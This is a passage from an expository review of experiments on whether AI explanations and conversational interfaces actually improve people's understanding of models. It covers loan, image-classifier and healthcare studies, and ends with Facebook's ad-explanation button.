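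Suppose a model misjudges 20 out of 100 loan applicants, and 8 of those 20 estimates look odd to the lender. If the lender asks for an explanation only when an estimate looks odd, they will never question the other 12, so better explanations won't help with those.

The 12 will also tend to be mistakes that the lender shares, like the bad exercise advice in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. If a lender already believes that women are riskier borrowers, a model that has learned the same prejudice will seem to work well. Chan's results also suggest that a lender whose pay depends on repayment may prefer not to look, even if they have doubts.

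This also makes it risky for a company to judge its system by how often people click "why?". People may rarely click because the outputs are right, or because they are wrong in ways that users find convincing. They may also have found earlier explanations too slow or confusing, or they may prefer not to know. To tell these reasons apart, the company would have to check some of the cases that nobody asked about.

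## How can felt understanding be told apart from real understanding?

A company that can't learn much from how often people click "why?" could ask users how well they understand the system, as researchers often do. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations generally raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but the results were mixed when researchers tested what people knew.

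Finding out what people have really learned requires a test, and tests that people can't pass without that knowledge are surprisingly hard to write.

### What each measure misses

Researchers have tried at least six measures. On the lending website, they would look like this:

| Measure | Question for the lender | What the answer can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How well do you understand the model, from 1 to 7? | Whether the lender knows anything about it |
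| Predicting outputs | What risk will the model give this new applicant? | Whether the lender is using common sense |
| Predicting the effect of a change | What happens to the estimate if the loan is halved? | Whether the lender knows when the effect would differ |
| Ranking features | Which features matter most to the model? | Whether the lender knows how they combine |
| Locating errors | Which of these estimates are wrong? | Whether the lender understands the model or just knows lending |
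| Comparing confidence with accuracy | How sure are you of each answer? | How much the lender knows |

The most common test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's outputs. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) defines a harder test, counterfactual simulation, in which the person changes a feature so that the model gives a different output. For example, a lender might have to find a change that would get an applicant a low-risk rating.

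Ranking features is easier, but a correct ranking can leave out what matters most, such as how the features interact. In the earlier two-feature model, a bad credit report affected the estimate only for people who borrowed alone. A lender could correctly say that the credit report and the second earner matter equally, yet wrongly expect a bad report to raise everyone's estimate.

Comparing confidence with accuracy shows whether people know how much they know. A lender who is 90% sure of each of ten predictions and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. But a lender who knows nothing can do well on this measure. If they guess whether each of ten estimates is high or low, are 50% sure each time and get five right, their confidence matches their accuracy exactly. The measure therefore can't show understanding without the test score.

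The format of the questions also affects how much people appear to understand. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) warns that multiple-choice questions can overstate understanding, because people may guess or may recognise an answer they couldn't have produced themselves, so its questionnaire also asks people to explain things in their own words. Those explanations can understate understanding, because people may struggle to put what they know into words.

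The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) had 271 people study a program that picks a restaurant for five friends from their ratings. Depending on the group, the program chose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the one with the most ratings above 3, or the one whose lowest rating was highest. Participants got either no explanation, a sentence about the rule, or that sentence with a bar chart.

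Participants without an explanation picked the program's next recommendation correctly 73% of the time and judged whether a given recommendation was correct 82% of the time, but they found a change that would alter the recommendation only 52% of the time. Part of the 82% comes from lucky guesses, because those questions had two possible answers and the others had at least four. The two kinds of explanation made no significant difference to the overall score or to how well people felt they understood the program. Participants may have been able to work out the rule from the friends' ratings and the earlier recommendations.

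### Right answers from common sense

Suppose a loan model uses only the applicant's postcode, but the lender assumes it uses credit reports. A researcher shows the lender ten new applicants and asks whether the model will rate each one high or low risk. For eight of them, the credit report and the postcode suggest the same rating, because people with bad reports often live in postcodes that the model rates as risky.

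The lender gets eight out of ten right without knowing anything about the model. If asked, they would also rank the credit report first, and their good score would seem to confirm that ranking. The mistake shows only in the two cases the lender gets wrong. If the researcher had chosen five applicants of each kind, the same lender would have scored 50%, no better than chance.

A test therefore needs cases where the model's answer differs from the common-sense one. It also needs a comparison group that takes it without having seen any explanations. If both groups score 80%, the test hasn't detected any learning from the explanations, even though 80% is far better than guessing.

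Another option is to measure common sense separately. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study of house prices, participants estimated both the true price of a house and the price the AI system would predict. If someone's two estimates are always the same, they are probably thinking about houses rather than the system.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, went further and designed a task where common sense was no help. Their 200 participants looked at wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI system would put each one in class A or class B. Lines in class A had an added peak and lines in class B an added valley, but random variation also produced peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of each line that supposedly determined the decision. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted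 20 more without it.

For 51 people, the heatmap was centred on the right part of the line. They got 69% of their predictions right on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Twenty-three of them scored at least 80%, while many of the others did little better than chance. Only 12 of the 23 high scorers could describe what the system was detecting. Nine described something else and two reported no pattern.

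It isn't clear what these 11 people had learned. They may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, which would be a real but limited kind of understanding. A researcher who used only the prediction test would have grouped them with the 12 who knew the rule.

The other participants saw heatmaps in which only 70% or 55% of the highlighting covered the right part. They scored 54% and 53% respectively, which is close to guessing, yet 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw accurate heatmaps. Self-ratings were weakly to moderately related to test scores in the group with accurate heatmaps (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43) and mostly unrelated in the others. Self-ratings were therefore least informative when the explanations were bad, which is when a company would most need to know that its users are confused.

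### Testing the lender

Chromik and colleagues combined self-ratings with a prediction test to find out whether people still feel they understand after being tested. They ran their loan experiment twice. In one version, 40 people from a university mailing list took part over a video call with a moderator. In the other, 107 crowd workers with university degrees completed it alone online. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

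Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's risk estimate for each. A cell was red if that feature had raised the estimate and blue if it had lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. Hovering over a cell showed the exact figure. Participants could sort the table, replace it with 16 new requests, or invent an applicant and see the model's prediction.

Participants rated their understanding on a 7-point scale that the researchers had explained beforehand. A rating of 1 meant they thought they could name the features and what the model predicts, 4 meant they thought they knew which features matter more than others, and 7 meant they thought they knew how much each value matters and how the features interact.

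The online participants first spent about five minutes with the predictions alone, a stage that the supervised group skipped. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, and took a test of eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's estimate for an applicant would fall into, and two asked which of three applicants would get the highest or lowest estimate. Finally, participants saw their results beside the model's answers and the explanations for them. These were their average ratings:

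| After this stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online ones rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring. The online participants' final ratings were even lower than those they gave before seeing any explanations.

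Their test scores suggest that they had reason to. Out of 8 questions, the supervised group got an average of 2.85 right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After ten minutes with an interactive explanation tool, people got about one more question right than they would have by chance. Their wrong answers were also closer to the truth than random ones would have been, so they had either learned something or known it already.

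### How much does the experiment prove?

Chromik and colleagues conclude that participants had an illusion of understanding, and the results fit that conclusion. But the online participants hardly changed their ratings when they wrote their explanations or took the test. Almost the whole drop, from 4.63 to 3.64, came after they learned how many answers they had got wrong. People who lower their ratings after a bad mark are responding sensibly to new information. The drop shows that they had expected to do better, but it differs somewhat from the zipper result, where people discovered the gap in their understanding themselves by trying to explain.

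Writing an explanation did lower ratings in the supervised group, by 0.65 on average, and nearly half of the participants rated themselves lower. Effort is the obvious explanation, since people who write hastily may not notice what their explanations leave out. Supervised participants spent 9.8 minutes exploring and 10.9 minutes writing, while online participants spent 3.8 and 6.7. But the experiment can't show that the moderator made the difference, because the two groups also came from different populations and only one had seen the predictions without explanations first.

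In the helicopter experiments, ratings fell partly because people kept answering the same question. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the fall online, where ratings stayed almost level through two repetitions and then dropped by a whole point.

More seriously, no group took the test without explanations. A participant who had never seen a coloured cell might still guess that the model gives high estimates to people with bad credit reports, and might also score 2.7. The experiment therefore can't show how much, if anything, the explanations taught people, or whether they caused the overconfidence. Online ratings were already 4.33 without explanations, and the rise to 4.75 could partly come from spending more time with the model. Waterschoot and colleagues did include people who got no explanations, and found that their participants' self-ratings also fell after a test. It seems that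 people can overrate their understanding of a system just from watching what it does.

The scale and the test also measure different things. Someone who chooses level 4 claims to know which features matter more than others, and the test had no questions about that. Predicting which of five ranges an estimate will fall into requires understanding closer to level 7. A participant could know that credit history matters most, truthfully rate themselves a 4, and still get only two or three questions right. The average of 4.75 may therefore have been less inflated than it looks. Asking participants to rank the features would have helped settle this.

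The best evidence of overconfidence is therefore the comparison between the groups. The online participants put in less work and made larger errors on the test, yet on average they were more confident in their answers. They also seem to have expected higher scores, since they tended to lower their self-ratings even when they got five of the eight questions right, whereas supervised participants with four right left theirs unchanged.

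### Experts, wrong colours and missing information

Most of these participants were new to AI, but professionals have also struggled to use explanations well. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two popular tools for understanding models, including the SHAP software behind the lender's list. According to Chromik and colleagues' summary, the data scientists took the tools' charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems with the data or the model.

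*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 119 machine-learning practitioners spent a fifth as much time on a task when they had interpretability tools, but were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the tendency to stop thinking once an answer seems good enough. Losing some accuracy to save that much time might be acceptable for routine work, but not for people whose job is to find out what is wrong with a model, and they may not realise they have made this trade-off.

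Explanations can also make people think better of a system that is obviously failing. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested this with AI systems that answer questions about pictures. For half of the items, the system received a greyscale copy of the picture while participants saw the original in colour. The study used only items that the system had answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale, so every mistake came from the missing colours.

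Eighty people saw only the system's answers, and another 80 also saw its explanations. Those who read the explanations rated the system higher on every ability, although Sieker and colleagues had expected the explanations to help people notice that it couldn't see colour. On a 5-point scale, the average rating for recognising colours in the greyscale cases was about 1.7 without explanations and 2.2 with them. For overall competence, the averages were about 1.7 and 2.0.

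Some of this may be reasonable, since an explanation that mentions a cylinder is evidence that the system can recognise shapes, even if its answer is wrong. But the colour ratings can't be justified this way, because the systems often named colours that they could only have guessed. Given a greyscale photo, one system answered that the season was autumn and mentioned the green trees as a reason. Trees are usually green, so the explanation sounded as if the system had seen them in colour.

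The ratings were still very low, because people could see the answers were wrong. Participants also judged a mixture of several systems, some with colour and some without, so they never saw one faulty system make the same kind of mistake thirty times. A regular user might eventually have worked out what was wrong.

The explanations in that study were misleading, but Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that people also draw false conclusions from accurate ones. They asked 200 people about models that predict the risk of chronic diseases. The models were simple enough for the researchers to be sure that every explanation was correct. For each explanation, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to two statements, one that the explanation settled and one that it didn't.

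One of the explanations was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model. It showed, for example, how much the model relied on body mass index (BMI) and insulin, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. A participant who accepted the statement that raising both would increase the risk was assuming something the chart didn't show.

People were fairly good at reading what an explanation showed. They correctly judged 68% of the statements that the bar chart settled, and 85% for a plot showing how the prediction changed with two features. They were much worse at recognising what an explanation left out. Their best result was 39%, with counterfactual explanations, and guessing among three options would give 33%. They did significantly worse than that with the bar chart and the plot, which they had found easiest to read.

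When an explanation contained the answer, people who got it right were more confident than people who got it wrong. When it didn't, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer", although the difference was significant for only two of the four kinds of explanation. The wording may partly explain this, because people who are unsure will naturally be drawn to "cannot infer" and report low confidence. Some participants may also have assumed that survey questions must have definite answers. But outside a survey, users aren't offered a "cannot infer" option, so they may be even less likely to think of it.

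### Assuming that the model thinks as you do

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people supply the missing information themselves. According to this theory, people start by assuming that an AI system will make the same decision they would. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given, and revise that assumption to the extent that the two differ.

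The theory is precise enough to calculate with. It covers heatmaps that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a system's choice of label. If x is the picture, e the heatmap and c a possible label, a person's belief that the system chose c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

The sum runs over all the possible labels c′. P(c | x) is what the person expected before seeing the heatmap. The other term, p(e | c, x), is how likely they would have been to give that heatmap as their own explanation for the label c. Yang and colleagues calculate it as

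p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ(1 − s))

where s is the similarity between the heatmap and the area that people would mark for that label, with 1 for a perfect match. The number λ, which the researchers estimate from the data, sets how quickly belief falls as the match gets worse.

Suppose the choice is between "toaster" and "quill", and the person is 80% sure that the system chose "toaster", because they see a toaster. The heatmap highlights a thin streak to one side. Its similarity to the area they would mark is 0.2 for a toaster and 0.7 for a quill. If λ is 4, the heatmap is e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the system chose "quill" as if it chose "toaster". The odds on "quill" rise from 20:80 to about 148:80, so the person is now 65% sure that the system chose it. If the heatmap had covered the toaster, they would have become more confident that the system chose "toaster".

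To test this, Yang and colleagues used 89 photos, 59 of which an image classifier had mislabelled. With no explanation, 41 people predicted which of two labels the classifier had chosen, and 46 others did so with heatmaps. Separate groups marked the areas they thought mattered for each label, and the researchers used these markings to work out the similarities.

In 73% of their predictions, people who saw no heatmaps expected the classifier to choose the correct label. With heatmaps, predictions improved by 14 percentage points on photos the classifier had mislabelled and worsened by about 3 points on photos it had labelled correctly. Across photos, the formula's results correlated strongly (0.86) with how well people's predictions matched the classifier's choices. Some of that success comes from the first group's answers, which the formula used as starting beliefs. But the formula did significantly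 better than those starting beliefs alone, so comparing heatmaps with people's own markings seems to capture part of how people read heatmaps.

The evidence for the starting assumption is weaker. People find photos like these easy to label, so "the AI will decide as I would" and "the AI will be right" lead to the same prediction. Participants may just have thought that image classifiers are usually accurate. A better test would use questions that people often get wrong and check whether they expect the system to make the same mistakes they do.

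Under either assumption, a person's test score depends heavily on which cases the researcher chooses. Someone who knew nothing about how the classifier works and always predicted the correct label would have matched it on only 34% of these photos, but would score 90% with a classifier that is right 90% of the time.

The theory would also explain why so many people misread the bar chart. Most people probably believe that a higher BMI is bad for health, so they could supply the missing direction without noticing. The theory also fits some of what Chromik and colleagues heard from the six participants who thought aloud while exploring the loan model. These participants expected some effects in advance, such as fewer dependents lowering the risk. When the model did something else, they looked for an example to help them remember it. One participant decided that self-employed people in rural areas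 were high risk, even though this made no sense to them, and missed that gender also played a part. Others had assumed that each extra dependent would push the estimate in the same direction, and called the AI's behaviour illogical when they found cases where it didn't.

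## Do people understand a model better when they can question it?

In some experiments, people who could question a model learned more about it. In others, they learned no more than people with a simpler display, and in one experiment, people who questioned a model through GPT-4 were much easier to mislead. Questioning should help because people can look into whatever confuses them instead of reading an explanation that a designer picked for everyone. For example, when a loan model gives an estimate that looks illogical, the lender could ask another question about it, or change the applicant's details and see what happens.

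### Experiments in which asking helped

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a simple model that screens applicants to graduate school. The model weights and adds up 15 attributes, such as test scores, then sorts the applicant into one of four groups, from strong reject to strong accept.

The researchers randomly assigned 199 people to one of five web pages. On two interactive pages, people could change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed. On two static pages, they could only browse a fixed set of applicants. One page of each kind also had a bar chart that showed how the attributes added up to the decision. The fifth page just listed the attributes.

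Participants then answered 12 questions. They predicted the model's decisions, picked the change that would help an applicant most, and worked out the effect of attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that common sense was no use. These were the averages:

| Page | Correct out of 12 | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
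| Static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static with bar chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive with bar chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

People with an interactive page got 1.5 to 1.8 more questions right than people with the matching static page. (The paper gives a gain of two questions, but that figure seems to include people who saw only the list in the static group.) They also felt, correctly in this case, that they understood the model better. The bar chart improved scores without raising people's ratings of their own understanding, perhaps because it showed them how complicated the model was. None of the pages changed how much people trusted the model.

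People using the interactive pages also took well over a minute longer for each extra correct answer, so part of the gain may come from their spending more time with the model. A bigger worry is that the page may have stayed open during the quiz, since the paper describes participants as "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If so, someone asked what happens when a hidden attribute rises from 40 to 70 could have tried the change on the page.

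*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by removing the explanations before the final test. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed the incomes of ten people, which measured what they could do with common sense. In each of ten practice rounds, they then guessed, saw the model's answer with explanations, and guessed again for a slightly altered version of the same person. Finally, they predicted the model's answers for the original ten people.

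One group saw all the explanations at once in a written report. The other clicked on questions from a list, such as which attributes mattered most or what would change the prediction, and the answers appeared one by one in a chat window. The groups started out level, but the one that asked questions did better on the final test (p = 0.004). Based on the test statistic, a random person from that group would have a higher score than a random person from the report group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

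The people who asked questions didn't feel that they understood the model any better, and they weren't more confident in their answers. They had learned something without noticing, whereas the usual worry is that explanations make people think they understand more than they do.

People who asked more about individual features also scored higher (a correlation of 0.51). The best performers typically asked which features mattered most and then checked what would happen if one of them changed. Yet the best and worst performers both rated the answers about changing a feature as the least useful. A designer who kept only the explanations users liked would have removed the ones the best performers used most. The correlation doesn't prove that asking these questions caused the learning, since conscientious people probably both ask more and learn more.

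The study's main weakness is that it analysed only 107 of the 200 people it recruited. The researchers excluded some for failing attention checks or rushing, but they also excluded anyone who justified their final answers by citing "Work Life Balance", an attribute that had random values and no influence on the model. The explanations always ranked it last. Someone who cited it might not have been paying attention, or might have read the explanations and failed to learn from them. Excluding the second group makes an interface look better than it is.

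People in both experiments could explore only what the designers had provided for. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, let 120 participants type any question they liked. Participants compared three image classifiers that gave the same label to the same picture, and had to choose the one that would be most accurate on new pictures. Their only clue was a picture for each classifier, highlighting the areas it had relied on. The researchers chose images where the better classifier had more sensible highlighting. For the label "Siamese cat", for example, the best classifier used the cat's head and body, while a worse one also used the background.

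After a first attempt, half of the participants discussed an example with what they thought was an AI system. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading the explanation by themselves. Both groups then took the same test again:

| Explainer and activity | Correct before | Correct after | Self-rating before (1–7) | Self-rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.17 | 5.43 |
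| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.03 | 5.30 |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% | 4.57 | 4.60 |

Grad-CAM draws a heatmap from the classifier's internal calculations, which LIME doesn't use. Conversation helped people with both methods. It also raised both groups' ratings of how well they understood the explanations by about 1.3 points, regardless of how well they ended up doing the task. After talking, people with LIME rated their understanding almost as high as people with Grad-CAM did, although they still chose the wrong classifier nearly half the time.

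A human expert typed the "AI system's" answers. Many participants asked about basic ideas, such as what a deep learning model is. An expert who can explain those and then describe what good highlighting looks like is close to tutoring them for the test. Rereading a page that you didn't understand the first time is also a weak comparison. The experiment shows that good answers to people's own questions can help a lot, but a well-written tutorial might have helped just as much.

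TalkToModel, which translates typed questions into commands, let people converse with real software. Slack and colleagues compared it with a dashboard in a user study and concluded that it helped people, including healthcare workers, understand predictions much better than existing systems did. According to He and colleagues, most participants preferred TalkToModel and did better with it. Mindlin and colleagues object that the study relied on participants' opinions and didn't rigorously test their understanding.

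These accounts are easier to reconcile if you consider that participants used the software to answer questions the researchers had set. A correct answer shows that someone could get the information from the program, which matters if they will always have access to it, but not that they could predict the model's next output without it.

### Ten loan decisions

A lender needs to predict the model and also decide when to ignore it. He and colleagues tested how well people make that decision. Each of their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model. The researchers chose the applications so that the advice was right for seven of them. One group saw only the advice. The other four groups could also question it, through a dashboard, one of two scripted conversations, or a free conversation with GPT-4.

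The self-reliance score is how often people kept a correct first answer when the model wrongly contradicted it. A score of 1 would mean that they always did. The table also shows how often people with a wrong first answer switched when the model correctly contradicted them:

| Interface | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Switched to correct advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% |
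| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Scripted conversation | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% |
| Scripted conversation about the user's own reasons | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% |
| Conversation with GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% |

Self-reliance fell by about half when people got a dashboard, and it was significantly lower still in the GPT-4 group. Scripted conversations had about the same effect as the dashboard. Most of the drop therefore came with explanations of any kind, and free conversation added to it.

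People with explanations also accepted more good advice, although only the plain scripted conversation produced a significant increase over no explanation. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Every group was less accurate than the model alone, which was right 70% of the time. Relying more on the model was reasonable for anyone who couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong, since their best strategy was to accept all ten. But the explanations should have helped people identify the three bad recommendations, and they evidently didn't.

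However, each person's self-reliance score depends on only three applications at most, and on fewer if their own first answer was also wrong. The model's confidence was also high for two of its three mistakes, and lenders might find low-confidence mistakes easier to catch.

### Did GPT-4 make people understand less?

He and colleagues also measured what they call objective feature understanding. Participants named the three features that had most influenced their own decision, and the researchers compared these with SHAP's ranking of what had influenced the model. Naming features near the top of the ranking earned a higher score. The GPT-4 group scored significantly worse than the dashboard group and both groups with scripted conversations.

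This group had asked for SHAP explanations more often than people with scripted conversations did, so they didn't lack the relevant information. GPT-4's paragraphs may have conveyed the ranking less clearly than a chart would have, but nobody tested this.

The score is also a doubtful measure of understanding. A lender who knows that the model relies mainly on credit history, but thinks this is a mistake, might base their decision on income instead. They would get a low score for saying so, even though they understand the model. The score therefore partly measures whether people reason like the model, which would explain why people with high scores also agreed with the model's advice more often (a correlation of 0.47) and kept fewer of their correct answers (−0.30). The GPT-4 result suggests, but doesn't clearly show, that people understood less.

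The paper is also inconsistent about the scripted conversations. In the abstract, the researchers report that the conversational interface can give users a better understanding than the dashboard, but their hypothesis test found no significant difference between the two, and they write that the hypothesis was not supported. Most of the measures of understanding were single statements that people agreed or disagreed with, such as "I can understand why the system provided specific explanations."

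He and colleagues think that an illusion of explanatory depth caused the overreliance. Unlike Chromik and colleagues, they didn't measure the illusion by comparing people's self-ratings with a prediction test, but inferred it from their results. The best evidence for their interpretation is that people who felt the explanations had improved their grasp of the important features kept fewer of their correct answers (a correlation of −0.29). But people who tend to trust automated systems in general also reported more understanding and kept fewer correct answers, so this tendency could explain the correlation without an illusion.

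The GPT-4 group tended to find the system less understandable, and to trust it less, than the other groups with explanations did, though these differences weren't significant. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fluent conversation gave people a false sense of understanding, since this group should then have found the system especially easy to understand. Its members may have deferred to GPT-4 because it was persuasive, or because they were tired after an hour of questions. The researchers also added this group after the others, outside their preregistered plan, so it may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out.

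### A conversation about the user's own reasons

He and colleagues designed the second scripted conversation to make people think harder before accepting advice. It follows Miller's 2023 proposal for evaluative AI, in which software gives people evidence for and against their own ideas instead of recommending an answer. If a participant had named income as a reason for their first decision, the assistant might offer to show how income affects creditworthiness in general. If the participant asked for the SHAP ranking, the assistant also commented on how their own three features ranked.

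This made no significant difference to trust or reliance compared with the plain script. Self-reliance was 0.26 with it and 0.23 without it.

This discouraging result isn't a full test of the idea, because participants could already see the model's recommendation. The assistant was therefore comparing their reasons with those of a system whose recommendation had just differed from their own view. A lender who learns that income came sixth in the model's ranking may conclude that they were wrong to care about income, though the model could equally be wrong to give it so little weight. Presenting evidence without any recommendation, as Miller proposed, might work differently.

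### When both groups can ask

The dashboard in the loan study also let people ask questions, since they opened a tab to get each explanation. Comparing it with a chat can show which way of asking works better, but not whether asking helps. Three studies from 2026 use the same kind of baseline.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, had 42 people predict hourly bike rentals. The study's model adds up a separate effect for each feature, such as temperature or time of day, and all participants could see these effects as curves. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

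One group could question an assistant that was built on an OpenAI model and had access to the prediction model. The other could open a fixed set of written questions and answers on how to read the curves. Everyone practised on 16 examples and found out after each one how far off they and the model had been. The researchers then tested people on new cases without the feedback or the help.

Both groups made more accurate predictions than the model, which was off by about 121 rentals on average, compared with 101 for people who had used the assistant and 98 for those who had the written answers. On questions about how the model behaves, the assistant group got 50% right and the written-answer group 47%, where guessing would give 20%. On questions about where the model goes wrong, they got 34% and 31%, where guessing would give 17%. None of the differences between the two groups was close to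 statistically significant.

Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this, because the differences were so small. That expectation is hard to justify with about 21 people in each group.

The results are compatible with anything from the assistant lowering people's understanding by about 9 percentage points to raising it by about 15. Participants also used the assistant's help only modestly, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when people ask a lot of questions.

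In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) suspected that interactive displays had done well in earlier studies partly because they contained more information. Someone who can edit an applicant's details sees predictions that don't appear on a static page. To separate information from control, they let all 64 participants, who were students in technical subjects, request as many counterfactual explanations as they liked during a 30-minute session. The participants had to work out which of five features, labelled A to E, affected an outcome called F, using data with no real-world meaning.

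One group had no control over how the explainer searched for counterfactuals. A second group had settings that the computer changed at random. The third group could use sliders to make the explainer more or less likely to change a feature, or to stop it from changing that feature.

People with sliders explored about twice as much as people with no control, but they didn't learn more. They scored an average of 7.4 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for both people with no control and people with random settings. The slider group was the most frustrated and rated its understanding at 3.05 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.27 for people with no control.

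Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the group with no control may have had an illusion of explanatory depth, because its members felt they understood more but didn't know more. But they scored 7.7 out of 10 and rated their understanding slightly above the middle of the scale, so they don't seem to have overestimated it much. The slider group may have underrated its own understanding because the sliders were annoying.

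The most recent comparison, *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, October 2026), is also the smallest. Five people with healthcare backgrounds used both a chat assistant and a dashboard to question a model of heart disease. The researchers had recruited ten people but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or of taking part only for the money.

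One question was which feature had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. With the assistant, four of the five correctly named the patient's resting blood pressure. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed the two rankings in neighbouring panels, and two people said they weren't sure which one to use. This is the confusion between local and global understanding, which the assistant mostly prevented by answering about the patient in question.

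The assistant caused a different confusion. When asked to describe the model that predicted heart disease, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat, instead of the small decision tree that made the predictions. Someone who makes this mistake might judge the decision tree by how well the chatbot writes.

Participants typically rated the assistant two points higher than the other interface on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, but they trusted the two about equally. All three people Barbu and colleagues interviewed wanted both combined. A study of five people can reveal problems like these but not how common they are.

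### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their different comparison groups. Cheng et al. and Mindlin et al. compared people who could explore or ask with people who could only read, and found clear gains. In the loan, bike and counterfactual studies, the comparison group could also call up explanations, and a more conversational or adjustable interface added little or nothing to what people knew. A company may therefore help its users by replacing a fixed page with clickable questions, but it has much less reason to expect an improvement from replacing clickable questions with a chatbot.

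The tests were also scored differently. In Mindlin's final test, an answer that matched the model's was correct even if the model was wrong, while in the loan study that counted as a mistake. A lender could learn from ten conversations that the model gives the most weight to credit history, predict its estimates well, and still follow it when its estimate is wrong. So asking questions could both improve people's understanding of a model and make them rely on it too much, and the two sets of results would not contradict each other.

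How much people learn from questioning a model also depends on the model. Cheng's admissions model simply adds up its attributes, so ten extra points on a test shift every applicant's total by the same amount, and what someone learns by editing one applicant holds for the next. The loan model in He's study combined many decision trees, which let features interact, so a lesson from one applicant is less certain to apply to another. Mindlin's income model was complicated too, but the practice cases were close variants of the people in the final test. A pilot study with 80 students had used randomly chosen practice cases, and the students struggled to apply what they had just learned. The gain from asking may shrink quickly as new cases become less familiar.

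Sample size explains some of the remaining differences between the studies' results. The interactive pages in Cheng's study raised scores by 13 to 15 percentage points over the static ones. The bike study was too small to rule out a gain of that size. The counterfactual study was about as small, but its scores varied less, so its results make it unlikely that sliders add more than about 6 points.

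Mindlin's experiment is the best evidence that the act of asking questions helps, because both groups had access to the same kinds of explanation and neither had them during the final test. But the people who asked questions saw one answer at a time, while the others saw the whole report at once. The questioners may have learned more because they chose what to look at, or only because there was less on the screen. Adding a third group that saw the same explanations one at a time, in an order set by the software, would show which reason is right.

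## Do the answers describe what the system actually did?

The system's answer may be false, so a person can ask a good question, understand the answer and still misunderstand the system. In most of the experiments so far, the researchers could compare an explanation with the model it described, but people who click "Why am I seeing this?" on a social network cannot.

### What Facebook's button left out

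Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), got around this problem by placing their own ads on Facebook, so they could compare the targeting they had chosen with the reasons Facebook gave. Thirty-five volunteers, mostly colleagues and relatives, installed a browser extension that collected the 26,173 ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for them. The researchers then ran 135 small campaigns for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice, and 96 of these reached at least one volunteer.

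A typical explanation had two parts. The first gave a reason, for instance that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. The second began "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad" and listed an age range and a place.

The first part never contained more than one reason. In 79 campaigns, the researchers aimed an ad at people with two or three attributes at once, such as an interest in both video games and photography. Every volunteer who saw one of these ads had all the targeted attributes, but the explanation mentioned only one.

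When the attributes were of the same type, Facebook's explanation always mentioned the most common one. Facebook counted 915 million people interested in video games and 659 million interested in photography, so it would mention video games. The rarer interest would better explain why the ad reached this person and not someone else. An advertiser could also hide a sensitive attribute by adding a very popular one. Quartz reported Facebook's response that it aims to catch such advertisers when it reviews ads before they appear.

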